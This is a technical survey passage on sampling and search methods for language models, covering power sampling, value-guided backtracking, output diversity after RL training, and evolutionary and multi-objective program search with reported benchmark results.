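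*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Karan and Du's method on harder problems, with Qwen3-4B-Base. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 both solved 10.0%, and greedy decoding solved 11.1%. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling solved 13.8% against 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but greedy decoding solved 13.3% with a small fraction of the compute. Across the AIME tests, power sampling raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. The gains on MATH500 therefore don't seem to carry over to problems that the base model rarely solves, where its most probable text is often not a solution at all.

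### Why exact values don't rescue beam search

When a separate scorer guides the sampling, the natural score for a partial response is its value, which is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the ways the model might complete it. If these values were known exactly, a sampler could draw from the tilted distribution without rewriting or particles. It would choose each token with probability proportional to the model's probability for that token times the value of the response with the token added.

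Rohatgi and colleagues point out that beam search can do badly even with exact values. For example, suppose $\beta = 1$ and the first token is A or B with equal probability. Every response that begins with A scores 2. Of those that begin with B, one in 100 scores 6 and the rest score 0.

- The value of A is $e^2 \approx 7.4$.
- The value of B is $0.01\,e^6 + 0.99 \approx 5.0$.

A beam of width 1 keeps A and returns a response that scores 2 every time. Sampling from the tilted distribution returns the response that scores 6 with probability 0.33, and the average score across samples is 3.1. Four samples include the best response 79% of the time. A wider beam would keep B here, but it would also drop B if enough other first tokens looked like A.

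The values are correct averages over completions, but a search for the highest score needs the best score that any completion can reach. A beam search guided by that maximum would find the best response even with a width of 1. But process reward models usually learn from how often the model's own completions succeed, so they estimate averages.

### A random walk that can go back

In practice, the values are estimates, and small errors in them can add up. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and any response containing a *c* is wrong. The estimated values are exact except that they overrate every partial response ending in *a* by, say, 10%. Step-by-step sampling then writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice over 100 letters, but over 10,000 the expected number of *a*'s is almost five standard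 deviations above the target's. The sampler's outputs are all still correct, but its typical outputs hardly overlap with those of the target distribution.

In another example, the estimates lag by one step, so each estimate depends on everything except the newest token. They can't help choose that token, so step-by-step sampling does no better than the unguided model. But the next estimate shows whether the choice was good, which would be useful if the sampler could go back.

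Their method, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), adds this one option. Half of the time it stays where it is, a technical device that guarantees convergence. Otherwise it chooses between its possible moves with these weights:

- It deletes the last token with a weight equal to the current estimated value.
- It adds a particular token with a weight equal to that token's probability times the estimated value of the result.

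Suppose the current partial response has an estimated value of 0.2 and there are two possible next tokens. The first has probability 0.7 and leads to a value of 0.1, and the second has probability 0.3 and leads to a value of 0.5. The weights are 0.20 for going back, 0.07 for the first token and 0.15 for the second, so the walk goes back 48% of the time. If the current estimate were 0.6, three times too high, the walk would go back 73% of the time, so it tends to back out of partial responses whose value is overestimated.

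Errors in the intermediate estimates don't change the long-run proportions in which the walk visits complete responses. If we multiply the weight of each move by the model's probability of the text it starts from, adding a token has the same weight as deleting it again. A walk with this symmetry spends long-run time at each text in proportion to the total weight of the moves from that text. A complete response $y$ has only one move, back by one token, with weight $p(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. The walk therefore visits complete responses in proportion to the reward-tilted distribution, which doesn't depend on the intermediate estimates.

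The estimates do affect how long this takes. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the truth and the final scores are exact, a walk over responses of $H$ tokens gets close to its long-run distribution in about $H^2(1+\epsilon)^4$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The walk may stop at an incomplete response, so it may have to run about $H$ times. A known modification brings the total back to roughly $H^2$. This is far less than the exponential time needed when drawing whole responses, but a 1,000-token response still takes on the order of a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary generation. Treating blocks of tokens as single steps reduces $H$.

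A second theorem allows larger errors as long as they are small on average over the target's responses, and it doesn't need exact final scores. Its guarantee is weaker, ensuring only that typical responses from the target keep at least a fraction of their probability. That fraction shrinks in proportion to $1/H$, and the proof needs about $H^5$ steps. Best-of-N can then find a high-scoring response using a number of draws proportional to $H$.

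Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB in small experiments. In one, they trained a model on strings of balanced brackets and gave it unusual beginnings to complete. With about the same number of calls to the model, no setting of two block-by-block methods (one based on best-of-N, the other on rejection sampling) beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target's distribution of lengths better than step-by-step sampling did, with an error of 70 against 92, and the two methods were about equal on two other measures.

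Another test required sentences without the letter e. The standard method blocks any token containing an e, which can leave the model in the middle of a phrase with no good way to finish it. VGB can backtrack, and a language model judge rated its sentences more coherent than the standard method's. In these runs, VGB stopped at the first complete response, which the theory doesn't cover, and it used more computation than the alternatives in most of the tests. Nobody has yet shown that it helps a large model with long mathematical solutions.

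### Slow mixing

A chain's mixing time is the number of steps it needs before its samples follow the target distribution. VGB's mixing time has a proven upper bound if the value estimates are good. QAlign and Karan and Du's sampler are only guaranteed to converge eventually, and Karan and Du warn that the mixing time can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

A chain mixes slowly when it has to undo an early decision. Suppose a solution has 20 equal steps, the first is wrong, and rewriting later steps can't repair it. If a fresh attempt is right once in 1,000 tries, the chain needs about 20,000 rewrites, because only one in 20 starts in the first step. Those rewrites generate as much text as 10,000 full responses, while independent draws need only about 1,000. The chain is better when the beginning is good and only the end needs work, because it can keep the beginning. But it favours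 a good beginning only if that raises the score of the complete response. If the scorer gives every wrong answer the same score, the chain accepts nearly every rewrite and soon loses a good beginning.

It is hard to tell from the results whether a chain has mixed. The accuracy of Karan and Du's method stopped improving after about ten rewrites per block, which could mean that the chain had reached its target distribution or that it was stuck. The stalled chains that Talwar and colleagues observed suggest that it was stuck.

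*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) uses a remedy from physics. It runs one chain with a high power, which stays near very probable responses, and another with a lower power, which moves more freely. The method occasionally proposes swapping the two chains' current responses. The first chain can then jump to a good response that the second has found, without passing through the improbable texts in between. The second chain still has to find that response, and running it takes more computation.

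## Does sampling noise give useful variety, and what makes later attempts better?

The weakness of sampling can be summed up by saying that its noise makes draws differ but doesn't make later draws better than earlier ones. The lack of improvement is true by definition for independent draws. The variety is less certain, because responses can differ in wording while sharing the same idea and the same mistake.

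### Records without progress

The best score rises with more independent draws, even though the hundredth draw is on average no better than the first. If no two scores tie, each of the first 100 draws is equally likely to be the best of them, so the hundredth has a 1% chance of setting a new record. On average, 100 draws produce about five records, half of them within the first seven draws.

Raising the temperature changes the distribution, but every draw still comes from that same new distribution. The Markov chains in the previous section do pass information from one response to the next, since each response starts as a rewrite of the last. Their responses tend to improve until the chain reaches its target distribution. After that, a new response is again no better on average than the one before.

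### Wording, approach and outcome

Programs that a model writes for the same task can differ in wording, approach or outcome. Two programs that use the same algorithm with different variable names differ only in wording. If one sorts the data and another builds a lookup table, they differ in approach. If one passes the tests and another fails, they differ in outcome. Best-of-N needs different outcomes, and different approaches help mainly because they are less likely to share a mistake. Someone who wants ten plots for a novel, however, wants different approaches for their own sake.

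Temperature affects wording most reliably. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared English and Czech texts from several models by the share of distinct words in a moving 100-word window. Every model's texts were at least as varied at temperature 1 as at 0, except DeepSeek's in Czech, although some models were close to human texts at both settings. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), two measures of vocabulary also came reasonably close to human levels at temperature 1. A moving window measures only the variety of words within a text, so a model could score well while writing the same story every time. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect of temperature on style.

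The effect on meaning is less predictable. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied models that repeatedly respond to each other. Within a run, the meaning generally moved further at intermediate temperatures than at temperature 0 or the highest setting. Separate runs still differed at temperature 0 because they started from different conditions.

A higher temperature can increase variety by adding mistakes. In *p-less Sampling* (2025), most samplers' outputs became much more diverse as the temperature rose, but their accuracy on mathematics and logic fell. In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) choose the most probable token when the model is unsure of the next one, because low confidence often means that the likely continuations are wrong. They argue against the common advice to add randomness at those steps, and report consistent gains in mathematics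 and general reasoning.

### Why heat brings in bad text first

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, looked for the cause in the next-token probabilities. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

They separate two quantities. Validity is the total probability of acceptable responses. Diversity is the effective number of valid responses divided by the actual number:

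$$\text{diversity} = \frac{e^{H}}{|V|},$$

where $V$ is the set of valid responses and $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over them. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 50 responses, $e^H$ is 50. If one response gets nearly all the probability, it is close to 1.

Suppose the task is to write three random digits. At each step the ten digits are the ten most probable tokens, and each token is 0.63 times as probable as the one ranked above it. Doubling the temperature has this effect:

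| Temperature | Valid responses | Effective number, out of 1,000 valid strings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 178 |
| 2 | 73% | 560 |

The higher temperature triples the effective number, but more than a quarter of the responses contain something other than digits, because the many improbable tokens also become more likely.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the loss compounds with length. Under assumptions like those in the example, a model that almost always stays valid has a diversity of at most about $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of positions with a real choice. With ten such positions, it effectively produces at most about a thousandth of the valid responses.

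Real models don't rank all valid tokens above invalid ones, which makes truncation less useful. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested single steps in story writing by having the model complete the text after each candidate token and using a judge model to check whether the result was acceptable. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the ranking. Any cutoff therefore either excludes good continuations or lets in bad ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

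They also built a filter that keeps only tokens already labelled valid, and used it only on the first two tokens of each response. They tuned the other methods for the most variety possible while keeping at least 80% of responses valid. Variety of meaning, measured by the distance between the responses' embeddings (numerical summaries of their content), was 0.40 with the filter, 0.33 with top-k sampling and 0.25 with top-p. The standard deviations are large, at 0.12 to 0.15, but the result suggests that models can produce many good openings that ordinary sampling rarely reaches.

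It is hard to say how alike language models' responses are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. Its best-known example was that their metaphors about time fall into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the responses in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the metaphors do not form two clusters. They also point out that the original paper compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, so some of the similarity came from answering the same question. Some similarity remained after they accounted for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

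### Does training narrow the output?

*Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models easily beat base models with one draw, but that the lead often disappeared with many draws and sometimes reversed. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern as a central paradox of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, where training improves pass@1 (the success rate with one draw) but frequently lowers pass@k (the chance that at least one of k draws succeeds).

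Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers an explanation of how GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the previous section, can eliminate a model's rare correct responses. GRPO draws a group of responses to each problem, here eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight are wrong, the group provides no training signal. A model that solves a problem in 1% of draws gets all eight wrong 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model more confident in general, which can eliminate the rare correct responses before any group contains one.

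Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times and measured coverage up to 256 draws. The protected version of GRPO first draws eight responses to each problem from the original model. If none is correct, it skips the usual update on that problem and instead penalises any movement away from the original model.

| Test set and model | 1 draw | 64 draws | 256 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, original model | 10.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
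| GRPO | 25.1% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
| Protected GRPO | 29.0% | 67.9% | 73.0% |
| MATH500, original model | 34.5% | 93.0% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 74.1% | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| Protected GRPO | 75.6% | 97.4% | 97.8% |

On Omni-MATH, plain GRPO still beat the original model at 64 draws and fell behind only at 256. All three runs ended below the original, but by just 0.2 to 1.5 points. On MATH500, GRPO slightly increased coverage.

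The averages may hide larger losses. Zhou reports that on problems the original model solved in roughly 0.2% to 10% of draws, GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points, while the protected version raised it by about 2. But Zhou lists 654 lost problems for this group in one table and only 201 across all groups in another, so either the tables count different things or at least one of the numbers is wrong.

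Narrowing doesn't seem inevitable. A single run with a uniform penalty for diverging from the original model also scored higher than the original at 256 draws (70.3%), as did a single run with training stopped early (70.2%). These results all come from one fairly small model and two mathematics benchmarks.

### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective would produce narrow output even if training worked perfectly. That objective, reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the original model, has the reward-tilted distribution from the previous section as its solution. For any two responses, the solution satisfies

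$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)} \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $p$ is the original model and $r$ the reward.

When $\beta$ is small, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. At $\beta = 0.001$, a response that scores 0.01 higher than an otherwise equal one becomes about 22,000 times as probable. If two responses have the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model has three correct approaches with probabilities of 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002, and everything else is wrong. The ideal result of training with a very small $\beta$ is a model that is always right but uses the first approach 90% of the time, the second 9% and the third 1%.

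This explains a lack of variety among correct responses better than it explains falling coverage. In the example, every correct approach became more probable, so pass@k rose for every k. Zhou makes the same point about the ideal solution, and therefore attributes the lost problems to the limited number of draws in training.

GX-Chen and colleagues correct the target by adjusting the rewards. By the formula above, two good responses end up equally probable if the rarer one gets a bonus of $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is. For the rarest approach in the example, the bonus is $\beta \ln 100$, or 0.0046 at $\beta = 0.001$. They report that this small change improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules.

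*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward term instead. A model that always gives the same correct answer earns the same average reward as one that gives a hundred different correct answers, so the reward does nothing to preserve variety. On this account, the divergence penalty only resists the collapse, and the remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome. Li and colleagues propose a third remedy, replacing the usual divergence with a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence wasn't enough by itself to preserve variety, so choosing a divergence probably takes more care than the standard intuition suggests.

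### Varying the ideas

Sampling adds noise one token at a time, but a few early decisions often settle a program's approach. To test how much a program's correctness depends on the idea behind it, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five plain-language solution sketches for each of 75 programming problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. Programs from the same sketch tended to be nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so generating more programs from a bad sketch seldom helps.

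Their method, PlanSearch, varies the ideas directly:

1. Ask the model for observations about the problem, usually three to six. One might be that a greedy search could work.
2. Form every subset of at most two observations, including the empty one.
3. Give the model each subset and ask for new observations that build on it.
4. Again form every subset of at most two of the new observations.
5. For each resulting combination, ask for a solution in plain language. Then tell the model that the solution is wrong and ask for another.
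6. Turn each solution into pseudocode, and the pseudocode into a program.

Four observations at each stage give 11 subsets at the first stage and 11 for each of those at the second, for a total of 121 combinations and 242 ideas. Many of the observations are false, but they are only meant to lead the model to different ideas.

Wang and colleagues tested this on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, with models from 2024:

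| Model | One draw | 200 independent draws | 200 PlanSearch programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |

The paper's headline compares 77.0% with 60.6%, but the figures come from different models. For Claude alone, the gain over independent draws is 21 points. The last two columns report coverage, so reaching those scores in practice requires tests that can pick out a correct program. They also compare equal numbers of programs, although PlanSearch generates a lot of extra text for each one.

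PlanSearch makes the proposals more varied but still doesn't make them converge, because no program's score influences the next idea.

Other methods vary the starting point. Scattered Forest Search, a 2024 method for writing code, grows several search trees from different initial programs and asks the model for different ways to improve each one. Changing the language the model reasons in can also add variety. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning in a mixture of languages at temperature 1 produced about as much variety as reasoning in English at temperature 2.

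### Asking for several answers at once

A model can't avoid repeating itself across independent calls, because no call includes the answers from the others. If a prompt asks for seven different programs in one response, the model can make the seventh differ from the first six. The seven programs are correlated draws, but the correlation is useful here because it can reduce repetition.

*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this inside an evolutionary search. Generating seven programs in one call saves tokens because the model reads the prompt only once. With a 5,000-token prompt and 1,000-token programs, seven separate calls process 42,000 tokens and one joint call processes 12,000.

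To find out whether the programs were also better, Yang and colleagues replaced each joint call with separate calls that used the same prompt. They ran both versions for about 800 programs on the uncertainty inequality, a mathematical optimisation problem where lower scores are better. Joint calls averaged 0.3306 (standard deviation 0.003) and separate calls averaged 0.3474 (standard deviation 0.004). So, at least on this problem with Gemini-3-Flash, joint calls had an advantage beyond producing more programs for the same money.

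On a circle-packing problem, the first of seven programs in a response improved on its parent 9.1% of the time, and at least one of the seven did so 32.7% of the time. The later programs therefore weren't just copies of the first. But more candidates can only raise this rate, so the increase is little evidence of whether generating seven programs in one call works better than generating them in separate calls.

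### What makes the proposals converge

To improve on earlier attempts, the system has to store them, select among them and base new proposals on the ones it selects. A toy problem shows why it needs to do all three.

Suppose a solution has ten independent parts, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. A fresh draft is entirely right about once in ten billion draws. Now start from a draft with every part wrong, rewrite one random part at a time, and keep the rewrite only if the number of correct parts doesn't fall. When $j$ parts are still wrong, a rewrite fixes one with probability $(j/10) \times 0.1$, so the expected number of rewrites is

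$$\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{100}{j} \approx 293.$$

Without selection, memory is useless here. If the system keeps every rewrite, each part is still right only 10% of the time, so the draft averages only one correct part, however many rewrites the system makes. Selection also needs a score that reflects partial progress. If the score only measures whether the entire solution is right, a draft with nine correct parts scores the same as one with none.

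An evolutionary loop for programs turns this into a practical method:

1. Start with one or more working programs and an evaluator that runs a program and returns a score.
2. Store the programs and their scores in an archive.
3. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring high scores but sometimes picking a weaker or unusual program.
4. Put the parent in a prompt, often with a few other programs and any error messages, and ask the model for an improved version.
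5. Run the new program and score it.
6. Add it to the archive if it beats the program it would replace. Many systems keep the best program of each of several types, so a new kind of program doesn't have to beat the overall leader.
7. Go back to the third step until the budget runs out, then return the program with the highest score.

For example, a model might first pack circles into a square by placing them on a grid. A later version might add an optimiser that adjusts the radii, and the next might move the centres as well. A model starting from scratch would have to come up with all of this in one attempt.

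The loop can favor candidates that scored well by luck, as best-of-N can. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) examined systems that evolve a set of instructions and model calls for solving AIME problems. The winning designs were more than 10 points less accurate on a later contest than on the problems used to select them, while simple majority voting dropped about 5 points. The later contest may have been harder, but the winners also scored lower when retested on the original problems. Retesting the top 20% of designs before choosing one led to a better choice.

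### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and a fair comparison

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was an early success for this kind of loop. It evolved short functions and found new constructions for the cap set problem, where the goal is to find large sets of points with no three in a line. The company's AlphaEvolve (2025) evolves longer programs and has improved several mathematical bounds.

A discovery shows that the whole system can work, but the evolutionary part may not deserve the credit. Gideoni and colleagues compared three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with \$20 of model use per problem:

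- Independent sampling draws programs from the same prompt and keeps the best.
- Conditioned sampling draws a batch of programs, shows the model a random subset of those that ran successfully, and draws another batch. It doesn't favour high scores.
- ShinkaEvolve is an open-source evolutionary system with dozens of settings.

All three used Gemini 2.5 models and the same basic instructions. AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so the table gives its published results, which probably took far more computation. These are six of the nine problems:

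| Problem | Better | Independent | Conditioned | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
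| Circle packing | Higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. Because the experiments were expensive, ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a few of these results could easily change. But there is no sign that its extra machinery gave it a large advantage.

The comparison between the two simple methods is more informative about convergence. Conditioned sampling did better than independent sampling on four problems, worse on two and equally well on three. It also did better on seven of ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. Showing the model earlier working programs therefore seems to help, even without choosing the best ones. In the toy problem, rewriting without selection achieved nothing because the rewrites took no account of what was wrong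 with the earlier attempt, whereas a language model can read an earlier program and identify its flaws.

The kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, may need a long search. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while both simple methods reached 438. Gideoni and colleagues note that models usually try to write down an arrangement directly instead of extending a known one, so iteration should matter for this sort of problem. But AlphaEvolve also had more expert guidance, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

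How people set up the problem often mattered more than the search. On the uncertainty inequality, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Expert hints also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found its best-known circle packing in all three runs with hints and in one of three without them.

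### Recombining attempts

A tree search extends one attempt at a time, so it can't join a good beginning from one branch to a good ending from another. Suppose a solution has two halves, and the model gets each right with probability 0.01, independently. It takes 10,000 drafts on average to get one that is fully correct. If the system can recognise a correct half, it needs only about 150 drafts on average to find a correct version of each, and can then combine them if they fit.

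*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea. The method's forward search keeps a pool of attempts. It can extend an attempt, merge two attempts, delete a weak segment, transplant a useful segment from one attempt to another, or join the beginning of one to the end of another. For programs and tightly connected proofs, a language model makes these edits, since cutting and pasting would produce nonsense.

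The backward search breaks the task into smaller goals that software or a model can check, and splits unmet goals further as the search goes on. An attempt's score on goal $g$ is

$$s(g) = \alpha V(g) + (1-\alpha) \times \text{average } s \text{ over its sub-goals},$$

where $V(g)$ measures how well the attempt meets $g$ directly and $\alpha$ sets the balance. For a goal without sub-goals, the score is just $V(g)$. Take a task with four sub-goals and $\alpha = 0.5$. An attempt that meets two of them but hasn't solved the task scores 0.25.

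When the search chooses two parents, it counts a sub-goal as met if either parent meets it. If attempts A and C both meet the first two sub-goals and B meets the other two, A and B together score 0.5, while A and C score 0.25. The search is therefore more likely to combine A with B than with C.

Xu and colleagues also argue from probability that ordinary draws nearly always fall in the typical set described earlier, while splicing pieces from separate draws can produce texts outside it. They acknowledge that most of these texts may well be worse, so the method depends on the sub-goals to find the good ones.

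An ablation on logic puzzles supports this. The search supplied examples for training a small model, and removing the recombination steps made the trained model worse. Removing the sub-goals did more harm. The search then had variety but no good score to select by, and the trained model was no better than one trained on ordinary samples.

Xu and colleagues also compared methods at the same computation budget per problem, using Qwen3 models:

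| Method | AIME: 4B, 8B, 14B | LiveCodeBench: 4B, 8B, 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 28.3%, 38.3%, 46.7% | 27.8%, 26.3%, 29.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 30.0%, 38.3%, 43.3% | 30.6%, 30.3%, 34.0% |
| Bidirectional evolutionary search | 30.0%, 39.4%, 49.4% | 31.9%, 33.1%, 37.1% |

The AIME differences are small for a set of 60 problems. The evolutionary search's lead over voting is larger on code, at 4 to 8 points, but voting is a weak way to choose a program. The search has the model write its own checks and uses them to select candidates. Comparing it with independent draws selected by the same checks would have been a better test of whether evolution finds better programs.

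On circle packing, adding the method to ShinkaEvolve raised the average of three GPT-5 runs from 2.478 to 2.623, with a best result of 2.632. Independent sampling also reached 2.632 in Gideoni and colleagues' experiment, on what appears to be the same problem. The models and budgets differed, so these results don't settle which method is better, but they show why every such comparison needs an independent sampling baseline.

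The case for evolutionary search is stronger when ordinary samples almost never succeed. Xu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several documents. With GRPO, 93% of the groups of sampled responses contained no correct answer, so most of the training gave no signal, and accuracy fell from 4.0% to 2.1%. Training on examples from Monte Carlo tree search raised accuracy to 4.3%. Examples from the evolutionary search raised it to 9.1% and took less time per training step.

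### Converging too early

A system that learns from its best attempts can also get stuck on them. Suppose one approach to a problem starts at a score of 0.6 and can't get past 0.8, while another starts at 0.4 but would reach 1.0 after ten improvements. A loop that always extends the highest-scoring program will converge on the first approach and never develop the second. Independent sampling would keep producing first versions of the second approach but would never improve them.

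Evolutionary systems try to prevent this in several ways. Many divide the archive into islands, separate populations that occasionally exchange programs, so that a weak but promising approach doesn't compete with the leader straight away. Xu and colleagues give a small bonus to attempts that haven't yet been parents, and choose parents more randomly at the start of a search than at the end. Conditioned sampling can start again from scratch.

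TurboEvolve adjusts how many programs it requests per response. The number rises by two after three rounds in a row without an improvement to an island's archive, and falls by two after three rounds in a row that each improve it. On circle packing, this reached a score of 2.635 after 212 programs on average, compared with 369 for the best fixed number. The adjustment saved computation but didn't change the final score.

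Yang and colleagues also tested two ways of starting the islands with programs from earlier runs. One allocated programs at random, and the other gave each island a cluster of similar programs plus a few strong ones from elsewhere. With the full collection, the choice made little difference. After they removed the best 20% of programs, the clustered islands kept improving for longer and reached a better final result than the random ones. Keeping approaches separate therefore seems to matter most when none of the starting programs is close to the best.

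Early convergence may also explain some of ShinkaEvolve's losses. Both simple methods beat it on eight of ten hard optimisation tasks, with 50 programs per task. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that building each program on earlier ones may have kept it working on poor approaches. They also suggest that it wasted attempts by editing parts of files instead of rewriting them. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

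## How can a search run around a model pursue several goals at once?

The evolutionary loops in the previous section rank every program by a single score. Many tasks have conflicting goals, such as writing a summary that is both complete and short. A search can pursue both goals without changing the model, but it has to keep several kinds of good result instead of a single best one.

### Dominance, the Pareto front and hypervolume

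Suppose a model has written three summaries of the same document, and two scorers rate each one from 0 to 1:

| Summary | Completeness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brief | 0.2 | 0.9 |

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The balanced summary would dominate one that scored (0.4, 0.5), but none of the three summaries dominates another. The Pareto front from the first section is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates. Nobody can list everything a model could write, so a search can only estimate the front, using the non-dominated outcomes it has found so far.

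Hypervolume measures how good such an estimate is. With two goals, each outcome $(a, b)$ covers the rectangle between itself and a fixed reference point, here (0, 0), and the hypervolume is the area that all the rectangles cover together. Counting the overlaps only once, the three summaries cover

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.41.$$

Without the balanced summary, the area is 0.32. Hypervolume grows when an outcome improves or a new outcome fills a gap, so it measures both quality and spread. It also depends on the reference point. If a summary that scores below 0.3 on either goal is useless, we can move the reference point to (0.3, 0.3). Only the balanced summary then counts, and the hypervolume is 0.04.

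### Why weighted sums miss the middle

The obvious shortcut is to combine the goals into one score. With weight $w$ on completeness and $1-w$ on brevity, the summaries score

- $0.2 + 0.7w$ for the detailed one,
- $0.5$ for the balanced one, whatever the weight,
- $0.9 - 0.7w$ for the brief one.

The weighted scores of the detailed and brief summaries always average 0.55, so at least one of them beats the balanced summary's 0.5. No choice of weights therefore selects the balanced summary, even though no other summary dominates it. If it had scored (0.6, 0.6), any $w$ between 0.43 and 0.57 would have selected it.

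A weighted sum with positive weights always selects a non-dominated outcome, because a dominating outcome would have a higher sum. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that weights can reach the whole front if the achievable outcomes, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The summaries don't meet this condition, because the line from the detailed summary to the brief one passes through (0.55, 0.55), which none of them reaches. A finite set of texts usually has gaps like this. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls outcomes that no weighted sum can find "unsupported", which is the standard term.

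Choosing between the detailed and brief summaries by coin toss would give an average of 0.55 on each goal, better than the balanced summary. That is fine if only the average matters, but each reader gets only one summary, and half of them would get the brief one, which leaves out most of the content.

Other formulas can select the balanced summary. One takes the best value found for each goal, here (0.9, 0.9), and picks the candidate whose largest shortfall from those values is smallest. The largest shortfall is 0.4 for the balanced summary and 0.7 for each of the other two. This formula still returns one compromise per setting, and someone has to choose the setting before seeing which compromises are available.

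### What the search needs

To find the whole Pareto front, a search needs four things, each of which prevents a different failure: a separate score for each goal, an archive of non-dominated candidates, a way to push candidates towards the front, and a way to spread them along it.

If the search stores only the sum of the two scores, the detailed and brief summaries are both recorded as 1.1. That total doesn't show which summary needs more content and which needs cutting. It also can't be used later to find the most complete summary with a brevity of at least 0.4.

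Without an archive, a search can go backwards. Suppose it holds one summary at a time and accepts a rewrite unless the current summary dominates it. Starting from the balanced summary, it accepts a rewrite at (0.3, 0.6), which is shorter but less complete, and then another at (0.4, 0.4), which is more complete but longer. The rule allowed both moves, but the final summary is worse on both goals than the balanced one. If an archive had still held the balanced summary, the search would have rejected the second rewrite.

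Spread alone isn't enough either. A summary at (0.1, 0.1) is far from all the others, so a rule that favours unusual results would keep it, even though all three original summaries dominate it. A search that only pushes towards the front can fill the archive with near-copies. The outcomes (0.90, 0.20), (0.89, 0.21) and (0.88, 0.22) are all non-dominated, but their hypervolume is only 0.20.

The model needs to propose candidates that differ enough for the search to select among them. Independent sampling can provide some of this variety, and keeping only the non-dominated samples extends best-of-N to several goals. Training methods such as Vector Policy Optimization are designed to make the model itself produce more varied candidates.

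### Non-dominated sorting

The standard procedure for combining these pressures is NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002. It keeps a population of fixed size N. As *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022) describes it, each round goes roughly like this:

1. Create N new candidates from the current N and pool them all.
2. Put every non-dominated candidate in front 1. Remove these, put the candidates that are now non-dominated in front 2, and continue until none are left.
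3. Fill the next population with whole fronts, starting from front 1.
4. When a front doesn't fit completely, keep its members with the largest crowding distance.

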